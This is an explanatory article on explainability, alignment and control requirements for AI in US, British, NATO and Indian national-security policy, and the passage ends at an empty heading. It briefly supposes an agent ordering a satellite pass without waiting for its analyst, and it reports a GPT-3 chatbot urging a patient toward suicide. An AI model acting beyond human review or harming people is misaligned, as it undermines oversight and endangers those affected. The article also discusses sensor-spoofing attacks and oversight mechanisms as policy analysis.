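# Explainability and controllability requirements for AI used in intelligence and national security

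## Why agencies are told to check AI decisions before use

Explainability and controllability requirements are conditions that an intelligence agency or an armed force sets for an artificial intelligence (AI) system before putting it into operational use. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a given output. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when needed. Agencies usually also require alignment, which is agreement between a system's behaviour and the aims and ethical standards people set for it. All three requirements respond to the same problem, which is that much of today's AI gives answers without usable reasons. An agency that acts on a wrong answer may send a missile to the wrong place or tell a president something false.

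### What agencies use AI for

Agencies collect far more than their staff can examine. A director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, once estimated that going through its next twenty years of imagery by hand would take 8 million analysts. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), who quote this figure in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, reviewed the public literature on how AI helps. AI automates routine work such as translation and transcription, filters collected material and flags items for a person to examine, and searches records of behaviour for patterns and outliers. Most commentators they read doubt that finding such patterns can predict a single event, such as a terrorist attack.

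AI has a better record at finding objects in images. In a 2017 experiment that Blanchard and Taddeo describe, a University of Missouri team used a neural network to search 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. The NGA now runs the imagery side of Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, according to the NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. It also helps in choosing targets. *AI ‘unchained’* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, when the NGA's director said it had substantially shortened targeting work.

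AI has begun to write intelligence as well as sort it. The NGA circulates products made without human involvement and uses a standard label to identify them as such, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced that his agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time; Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as the work of AI alone. Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgments and flag trends. He expected AI to determine who prevails in cyber security, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

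### How the systems work: an invented case

In a hypothetical case, an agency uses such tools together to find mobile missile launchers, heavy lorries that leave cover to fire and then hide again. A detector searches satellite images and flags possible launchers. A language model drafts an assessment from those flags and other reporting. An analyst reviews the draft, and a targeting cell, the staff who choose and vet targets, may then act on it.

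The detector is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It gives each small tile of an image a score for "launcher" and flags the tile if the score passes a threshold that people have chosen. A neural network computes the score through layers of simple functions, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as its input. The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside those functions, which determine how strongly one value affects the next. To train the network, developers run thousands of labelled tiles through it, compare each score with the label, and have a program repeatedly shift the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. They do not set the parameters by hand or write rules such as "a launcher has eight axles".

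In *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an episode of the US Army podcast The Convergence, Mark Bailey, a department chair at the National Intelligence University, which serves the US intelligence agencies, compares training a neural network to fitting a line through points on a graph. A line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, and each has a meaning. If fuel burned is plotted against distance driven, for example, the slope is the fuel used per kilometre. A neural network is also a function fitted to data, but it may have billions of parameters, and nobody can interpret them in that way.

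A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. It produces whole paragraphs by repeating this prediction. This procedure does not ensure that the paragraphs are true, and a plausible but false statement is called a hallucination. An agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them. It chooses a step, carries it out, and uses the result to choose the next one. In the launcher case, an agent might order a second satellite pass without waiting for the analyst.

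### Bailey's argument, premise by premise

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, Bailey (2023) asked the US intelligence agencies to check before deploying any AI system that its decisions are explainable and align with human ethical standards, and that people can control it. He added that as systems grow more capable, the agencies "must fully understand" the systems' decision spaces to guarantee that they can anticipate catastrophic outcomes and stop them before deployment. A decision space is every output or action a system could produce from any input it could receive. The short paper was published in a university series meant to start conversations, and it gives Bailey's own opinions, not the policy of any US agency.

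Bailey points out that people can often guess what someone else will do by imagining themselves in the same position, because humans share basic emotions and facial expressions across cultures. He calls treating a machine this way anthropomorphic bias, and would prefer people to think of AI systems as optimisers. An optimiser is any system that drives towards particular outcomes among those possible, given its constraints and starting conditions. Natural selection, for example, drives species towards fitness without having a mind. Human minds are a small part of the full range of optimisers, and within that range even Einstein and the village idiot are close together. Bailey thinks experience with human minds is a poor guide to other optimisers.

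Bailey defines the explainability problem as "our inability to rationalize AI decisionmaking". A driver forced to choose between hitting a child and crashing the car can explain the choice to a jury, but a neural network in a self-driving car can't, and an engineer who inspects it finds only parameters. Bailey traces this problem to the difference between AI and human minds, but that difference can't be what makes a system opaque. A straight line fitted to data is at least as unlike a human mind as a neural network is, yet Bailey himself counts such simple models as relatively explainable. Opacity comes from the number of parameters and the way they combine, which vary from one system to the next.

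The alignment problem is "our inability to ensure that AI systems' behavior aligns with human ethical standards". Bailey reasons that a human driver has the capability to swerve or not and a separate motive, presumably to limit injury. He does not regard an AI system as a moral agent because it has learned parameters but no separate motive. Cultures also disagree about ethics, which makes it hard to program any one standard. An agency can still check whether a system's recommendations comply with a list of protected sites without deciding whether the system has motives.

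Bailey adds that AI systems are mesa-optimisers, optimisers that sit inside a larger optimising environment and often settle into a state that is less than ideal for it. In his example, natural selection favours honeybee hives in which only the queen breeds, but workers sometimes lay eggs and protect their own offspring over hers, leaving the hive in a less efficient state that is hard to reverse. Similarly, training pushes a network towards low error on its examples, and the result may differ from what the programmers intended. The launcher detector, for example, might respond to freshly cleared forest tracks because most of the launchers in its training images stood on them.

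Alignment researchers generally use the term more narrowly, for a trained model that itself searches among options for the one that best serves some internal objective. A given network may or may not do this, and an image detector probably doesn't. Bailey's worry still applies, because a detector that depends on forest tracks is dangerous either way.

Bailey explains the control problem, "our inability to influence the behavior of generalizable AI systems", using a 1948 classification of systems by complexity from the engineer and mathematician Warren Weaver. Equations can predict a simple system, such as two bodies in orbit. In a system of disorganised complexity, such as billiard balls scattered across a table, nobody can track every ball, but statistics can describe the probable outcomes. Organised complexity lies between these two. Many parts interact in structured ways, so nobody can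 follow them all, and averages are misleading. Such a system may absorb one disturbance and break down under another. Bailey places AI in this group and expects the difficulty to grow as agencies connect AI systems to one another.

He concedes that the existing controls were adequate in 2023, because most applications did a single task and a person could filter the results, but he predicts that human review will not keep pace. He also describes the existing rule as stricter than its text. He says it requires a person to approve or supervise every AI decision, whereas the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

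The paper's evidence is thin. It consists of a grotesque image of a woman that nobody had requested from an image generator, and a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3 that encouraged a patient to commit suicide. Bailey correctly says that nobody could have predicted either output from the model's parameters. But evaluators found the chatbot's failure by running it in a controlled study of its fitness for medical use. That supports checking AI systems before use, and it also suggests that a check can work even when evaluators don't understand how a model's parameters produce its output.

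On The Convergence, Bailey said that without an explanation it is really difficult to ensure alignment, and without alignment it is much harder to keep control. Control is harder without alignment, but the three problems are less closely linked than this suggests, because some forms of control need no explanation. For example, a targeting cell can refuse to act on any flag that lacks a second, independent source, and this rule works just as well if nobody knows why the detector raised the flag.

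### Counting the inputs

Bailey demands that agencies "fully understand" decision spaces. A few pages later, he calls the set of possible solutions in such a space "vastly larger than we could ever hope to imagine". The two statements conflict if understanding a space means examining every case in it, because there would be too many to examine.

Suppose the launcher detector takes in greyscale tiles of 64 by 64 pixels, and each pixel has one of 256 levels of brightness. Each tile has 4,096 pixels, so there are 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible tiles, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels has 256⁶⁴ possible versions, about 10¹⁵⁴. A computer checking a billion billion patches every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has too many possible prompts to check, with about 10⁹⁴ that are only twenty tokens long.

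Nearly all of those tiles look like static, and no satellite will ever return them, but the number that remain is still unmanageable. Ten conditions that matter to the detector, such as season, cloud, sun angle and camouflage, with ten settings each, give ten billion combinations for a launcher in a single position. An enemy can also choose some of the inputs. In a later HSToday column, *Beyond the Sandbox*, Bailey cites experiments in which researchers manipulated the input to laser sensors and made a system detect obstacles that were not there.

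A proof can establish that something is true in every case without checking each one. For example, we know that the order of two whole numbers doesn't affect their sum, though nobody has added every pair. Engineers of safety-critical systems look for similarly general knowledge. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is insufficient where people need very high confidence, and that assurance also requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation. Such understanding is scarce for large neural networks. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and "flag a tile only if it shows a launcher" has no mathematical definition.

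A weaker demand, based on outcomes, is still possible. People can name a strike on a school bus in advance as an outcome to prevent, even though they can't list every input that could lead to one. An agency can list the outcomes it must not allow, test hard for ways the system could cause them, and put a barrier between the system's output and the action it could trigger. It then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use. This would not "guarantee" anything in Bailey's sense. It is also easier for the targeting cell than for the language model, because a rule can block strikes inside a protected zone, but no simple rule can detect a misleading sentence.

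### Bailey's later work

Bailey's book *Unknowable Minds* (2025) extends the argument to autonomous weapons and is more pessimistic about understanding AI. It opens with a fictional system, Titan Mind, that safeguards a nation's security and reacts unpredictably to a simulated attack. Bailey returns to the honeybees in a chapter on emergence, in which a whole system behaves in ways nobody could predict from its parts. Later chapters cover proportionality in war, the spread of the technology and ways to avoid an arms race. According to Air University Press' review, Bailey argues that humans may never fully understand how AI makes decisions. He also writes that its unpredictability "must first be understood if AI is to be broadly integrated into warfare".

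Together, those two claims come close to a case against broad military use. Kauffman (2025) reads *Unknowable Minds* much that way in a review, and quotes its call to "abandon our inclination to seek greater technology simply for its own sake". The Air University Press reviewer, an Air Force captain, admired the book but found parts of it speculative, especially on AI consciousness and the unknowability of machine intentions, and thought scientifically minded readers might want more empirical grounding.

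In the same year Bailey put his name to something much more workable. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, start from the Pentagon's Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-step scale on which step 9 means that a system has proved itself in operation. They object that an AI system can reach step 7, a prototype in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their alternative has five criteria:

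- alignment with commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement
- justified confidence, meaning trust that test results support
- governance, including audits, records and a way to shut the system off
- data that represent the conditions of use
- people with the training to work with the system

Browne and Bailey say that complete confidence is impossible and that complete assurance of alignment arguably is too. A system that nobody can explain may fail the assessment. If leaders judge that they need it anyway, they have to waive the requirement knowing the drawbacks. This rule is much less strict than the guarantee of 2023, and it is better because an agency can comply with it, but much now depends on where the thresholds are set. Browne and Bailey would hold back a system that hallucinated in 10% of trials, but they say that how much error is tolerable depends on whether the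 system controls a weapon or only offers advice.

Agency leaders are unlikely to accept a standard stricter than justified confidence. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in the summer of 2026 that his agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because "it doesn't exist", as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. His position is compatible with requiring justified confidence, provided somebody does the testing, but not with requiring a guarantee.

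On The Convergence, Bailey advised starting with low-risk uses, such as helping analysts get through large quantities of data, with a person checking the results. The launcher case shows why it is hard to call a use low risk. Sorting images and drafting text do no direct harm, but the targeting cell acts on the results, and the analyst in between may be a weaker check than it appears on the diagram. Debora Pfaff, a colleague of Bailey's at the National Intelligence University, gave her own views in a research note that the CIA (2026) published. She warned that AI drafts sound authoritative and that analysts short of time may accept them uncritically. She also thinks that such tools influence how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. A commander who reads a confidently worded paragraph about a launcher in a forest clearing may be unable to tell that it rests on a single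 tile with a score just over the threshold.

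## Which rules govern fielding

Whether anyone had to check the launcher detector before its flag reached a commander depends on where the detector is used, because the United States has no single rule for fielding AI (putting it into operational use). A Pentagon directive covers weapons. A White House framework covered most other national security uses from 2024 until June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with a memorandum, NSPM-11. Two sets of ethical principles from 2020 underlie these rules. All of these documents contain a good deal about how people should control a system but very little about how to explain what it did.

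### The principles of 2020

The Secretary of Defense adopted five principles in February 2020, under which the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains their text and makes them binding on weapons that use AI.

Explanation comes under "traceable". Relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and auditors must be able to examine the methods, data sources and design documents. For the launcher detector, this means recording which satellite images the developers used, who labelled them and which version of the detector is running. Good records might show that most of the launchers in the training images stood on forest tracks, but an analyst could not learn from them why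 the detector flagged a particular tile.

The "governable" principle covers control. It requires the Pentagon to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they behave in unintended ways. The "reliable" principle ties testing to explicit, well-defined uses, so a detector's passing tests on desert imagery does not show that it works on forest imagery. The principles have little ethical content beyond keeping staff responsible for the AI they develop and use, and committing the department to deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.

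The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* in July 2020. The principles commit the agencies to obeying the law, to objectivity, and to human judgment, especially where an action could deprive someone of civil liberties. A companion ethics framework lists questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. It goes further on explanation than the Pentagon's principles by recommending methods that let users and overseers understand, where practicable, how and why a system produced its outputs. But the framework is guidance, so staff use their judgment as they work through the questions, and a poor answer does not by itself stop a system from entering use.

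### Weapons: Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version depends on the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

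The rules for the launcher detector depend on how it is used, even though the network and its weaknesses stay the same. Suppose engineers install it in a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit. If the crew sends the munition against one launcher that the targeting cell has picked out, it is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the crew sends it to find and hit any launcher of that model in a forest, it is autonomous and needs approval from some of the most senior people in the Pentagon. If the detector instead stays in an office and flags tiles for an analyst, the directive probably doesn't apply, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

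Some analysts want to move this boundary. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for keeping the present definitions but tightening them. The CSIS proposal would matter more for intelligence work, since it could bring an analyst's detector under rules that now cover only the weapon.

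**Human judgment and control.** Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. This does not require a human in the loop, a person who approves each action. An autonomous weapon by definition acts without that approval, so commanders must exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to use it. The quoted phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

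A weapon must complete its engagement within the time frame and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must show the system's status, make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

One clause of the directive requires designers to build weapons from technology and data that are open to inspection and audit, and "explainable by relevant personnel". Because the clause covers only the technology and data, an engineer who can describe how the network learned from labelled tiles arguably satisfies it, even if nobody can explain any individual flag. The duty also scales with the harm that an unintended attack or a hijacked weapon could do. Before approving a weapon, senior officials verify that it is consistent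 with the 2020 principles, which include traceability, but they do not check explainability as a separate item.

**Testing.** Weapons must be tested realistically against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it requires further testing to check that it has not degraded a critical safety feature.

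The rules aim for "sufficient confidence", which is close to the justified confidence that Browne and Bailey propose and far weaker than the guarantee that Bailey wanted in 2023. The Department of Defense's glossary says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

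**Senior review.** Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place. At that second review they verify, among other things, that:

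- the controls, doctrine and training have proved that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force
- somebody is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs or the use of the weapon that could cause failures
- tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
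- lawyers have completed a legal review

An approved weapon must be approved again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. This is sensible for machine learning because retraining a detector on new images can make it behave quite differently, even if its name stays the same.

The exemptions are wide, however. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do human-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment rather than people, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon discloses little about how it applies these rules, though a spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had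 yet needed a senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Everything else: the 2024 framework

President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, led to the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, a companion document for the uses that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, the government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command and similar work, and sorted uses by risk.

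Agencies could not use AI for some purposes. They could not use it to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, for example, or to take a human out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use it for some other purposes only under certain conditions. An agency could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates. It could circulate analysis based solely on AI output only with a warning that made this clear to readers. The report that the CIA announced in April 2026 as its first by AI would have needed such a warning if AI alone produced it.

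A second category, "high-impact" AI, covered systems whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that certain listed uses were high-impact, including identifying people in real time for military action using only biometrics, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. The list was not exhaustive. It did not include finding missile launchers, but a launcher detector that a strike depended on would surely have met the definition.

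Before using such a detector, the agency had to write a risk and impact assessment. The assessment had to state the detector's purpose and show that it suited the task better than alternatives such as hiring more analysts. It had to describe how the detector might fail, perhaps by responding to forest tracks or plywood decoys. It also had to cover where the training data came from, whether they matched the range of scenes on which the detector would be used, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If the expected benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

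The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have people who had not helped build it evaluate it. Operators needed training on the system's limits and expected failures, and the agency needed a way to counter overreliance, in which people accept a machine's answer without enough thought. An identifiable person had to be accountable for decisions based on the AI. Once the system was in use, staff had to keep monitoring and testing it.

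An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time by finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to report each waiver to the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies each had to publish a yearly count of waivers.

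Though detailed, the framework did not require anyone to be able to explain an output. Operators needed only "a general knowledge" of how the system worked. The framework encouraged agencies to draw on other documents, including the intelligence agencies' 2020 ethics framework, so explainability was covered only by optional guidance.

### NSPM-11

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and applies to the "national security enterprise", which comprises the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies, and any other agency with a national security role. A single policy with four pillars therefore covers both weapons and office software.

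*Adoption* means that agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay, in keeping with the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy. *Adaptation* means starting with commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building in-house where security or the mission rules that out. Using commercial models makes explanation harder in practice, because the vendor may not disclose its training data.

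*Assurance* holds the technical conditions. Agencies must ensure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and they must test it. The White House defines the four properties as follows:

- Reliability is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and these include circumstances "outside intended operating conditions".
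- Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives".
- Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

Robustness is potentially the most demanding of these because it covers conditions that nobody planned for, but the definition sets no minimum, so someone else has to set one. A detector that finds only one launcher in ten under heavy snow is still maintaining "a level of performance".

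The definition of controllability has no time limit, which matters especially for weapons because a missile strike can't be undone. An editor who notices a false sentence in an AI-written draft the next morning can still correct it and warn its readers. Directive 3000.09 is stricter on this point, because it requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get input from its operator when it can't stay within the limits its commander intended.

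Explainability is missing from the memorandum, which doesn't require that anyone be able to say why a system produced an output. The words "transparency" and "traceability" don't appear in it either. Steerability, which involves shaping a system's internal behaviour, comes closest, but it doesn't require understanding that behaviour. Developers shape a network's behaviour through training without knowing what the individual parameters mean.

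The assurance pillar also covers another kind of control, which is who can switch a system off. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on. The background is a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes how Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its model from lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of no more than a year.

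Part of this clause has a good safety reason. Test results apply only to the version tested, so a supplier that updates a model without notice can invalidate them. But the clause also removes an outside check, because a company that sees its system doing harm can no longer withdraw it on its own judgment.

The fourth pillar, *Accountability*, contains most of the memorandum's ethical content. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain answerable for this. It adds no separate ethical test for harm to civilians, which is left to the laws, policies and guidance that already apply to an operation.

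### What has followed since June

The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office had the same deadline to replace the 2024 framework with a policy on governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was due then too.

Neither the revised directive nor the governance policy had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release, so three months without a published successor suggest that the revision is late, though the department may have issued it without an announcement. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 directive remains the one for weapon programmes to follow.

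The Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to two White House officials by 3 October. TEVV checks that a system meets its specification and works for its intended use. The methods are to be published only after that review, and only "where appropriate". They may therefore be complete, unfinished or secret, and the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the public which.

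Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote in June to question whether the directive's 90-day deadline allowed enough time to analyze the risks to US troops, and to ask how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, in the hope that the host country would then restrict American bases or overflights. Delaying the directive would be better than issuing it without addressing that risk.

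### Whether NSPM-11 removes safeguards

The White House's *Fact Sheet* defends the change by calling NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single suppliers. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, describes the change as a loss because NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the old framework's prohibited uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when constitutional protections also cover non-citizens in the United States.

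Several of the framework's bans covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, and remains so. Other provisions went further, and NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the ban on inferring people's emotions, the testing condition for civilian casualty estimates, or the nuclear clause. The duty to weigh risks against benefits in writing before using high-impact AI is also gone, as is the public count of waivers. The duty to warn readers about AI-only analysis has lapsed too, although the NGA labels such products anyway and the intelligence agencies' analytic standards separately require writers to describe their sources.

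Michael Horowitz, who once directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He points to its requirement for a human chain of command, with commanders responsible for using AI appropriately, which experts from both parties had long advocated and Biden's memorandum also included. In an essay published alongside Horowitz's, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, calls the assurance standard precise. As he reads it, agencies must secure a system, test it before use and monitor it in operation, and the system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong".

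That last phrase goes further than the memorandum, which provides for "corrective action as needed". That might mean cutting a system off at once or filing a report about it. Nguyen concedes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and most of those means, including the TEVV methods and a planned test range, did not yet exist when he wrote. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved. Horowitz doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, however well it is worded.

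Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as a turn towards caution and singles out its call for rigorous testing as a departure from earlier guidance. He is comparing it with the Trump administration's own guidance from 2025, when the administration was dismantling Biden's AI rules. NSPM-11 is more careful than that guidance but looser than the 2024 framework, which already required realistic testing and specified what an agency had to do with the results. Much of the disagreement between Klare and EPIC comes from this choice of baseline.

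For weapons, the case for continuity is stronger so far, because Directive 3000.09 remains in force until the Pentagon replaces it. For intelligence and other uses, EPIC is right for now, because the duty to assess a high-impact system before using it is gone and no public document has replaced it. This could change quickly. NSPM-11 requires the governance policy to be as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office memorandum that sets rules for civilian agencies. Those rules keep a category of high-impact AI and require testing and an impact assessment before use. A governance policy that copied them would restore much of what the framework contained.

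The two sides have little to dispute on explainability, because the 2024 framework had no binding explainability rule for non-weapon systems that NSPM-11 could remove. The closest thing to such a rule in US policy is the clause in Directive 3000.09, and whether it survives depends on a revision that nobody outside the government appears to have seen.

### What Congress has done

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, mostly set up bodies to write later rules. The Pentagon must form a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, and a steering committee to consider how the department should adopt and oversee more advanced AI. The act also provides for security requirements for AI the department buys. Another provision requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, which at least makes use of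 the urgent-need exception visible outside the department.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 bill on 10 June 2026, five days after the president signed NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also spells out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its action. Fail-safe mechanisms would have to allow manual control, and the people in charge would have to receive adequate monitoring data. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so that a president or defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a new directive.

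It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. This comes nearer to explainability than anything in NSPM-11. For a program built on written rules, the record could show exactly which rule the program applied. A neural network's "logic" is a very long calculation, which engineers could store in full without anyone being able to read it as a reason. Investigators could still use the records to rerun the case after a bad strike and see which inputs were decisive.

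The draft has two other provisions on catastrophic failure. It would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would put part of the lost nuclear clause into statute, though it leaves out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for making sure that weapons work in realistic conditions. The draft was a committee's text in June and would become binding only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

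### Britain, NATO and India

The British rules come closer to requiring an explanation of outputs. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024 to implement five ethical principles it had adopted two years earlier. Under the principle of "understanding", the relevant people must have an appropriate grasp of AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to gain it. Project teams must also assess ethical risks, and the riskiest projects need approval from the most senior levels. The ministry accepts that complete transparency about every system isn't practical. A British analyst using the launcher detector would have a stronger claim than an American one to some explanation of why it raised a flag, though the rule doesn't specify how much.

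NATO's 2021 AI strategy explicitly names explainability in its six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The text on explainability and traceability is milder than its heading. AI applications are to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with the help of review methods and procedures, which is roughly what the Pentagon means by "traceable". Governability likewise includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. The allies have committed to these principles, but each country largely decides how to apply them to a particular weapon.

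India's armed forces have had a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI (ETAI) since October 2024. It is mainly a set of criteria for evaluators, and its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It places explanation under transparency, as many civilian codes do, but has no separate principle for human control. NSPM-11, by contrast, includes control among its four technical properties and omits transparency.

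| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Explanation | Ethics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles (2020) | Binding on weapons through Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate understanding; auditable records | Responsibility; less unintended bias | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
| Intelligence principles and framework (2020) | Guidance; agencies must align it with NSPM-11 | Understandable methods where practicable | Law, objectivity, civil liberties | Human judgment and accountability |
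| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In force; no public sign of the revision | Technology and data "explainable by relevant personnel" | Law of war; 2020 principles; legal review | Human judgment; ability to end an engagement; senior review |
| 2024 framework | Ended with NSM-25 in June 2026 | No requirement | Prohibited uses; risk assessment | Human oversight; monitoring |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force; follow-up documents not public | No requirement | Existing law; no censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance | Steerable and controllable by design |
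| Senate draft for 2027 | Committee text of June 2026 | Records of target-selection data and logic | International law; nuclear launch ban | Supervision, intervention, manual fail-safe |
| JSP 936 (UK, 2024) | In force | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs | Ethical risk assessment | Human responsibility; approval by level of risk |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Named, as "explainability and traceability" | Lawfulness; bias mitigation | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
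| ETAI (India, 2024) | Evaluation framework | Under transparency | Fairness; privacy | No separate principle |

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014 but have not produced a treaty. They still have not agreed on whether any international rules would be legally binding.

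## Explaining how a classifier reached its result

Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that relevant personnel can explain, and Britain's JSP 936 calls for an appropriate understanding of outputs, but neither specifies what counts as an explanation. People use the word for a model simple enough to read, an account that a separate calculation produces after the model answers, and a record of how developers built the system. An agency can have any one of these without the other two.

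### Who needs which explanation

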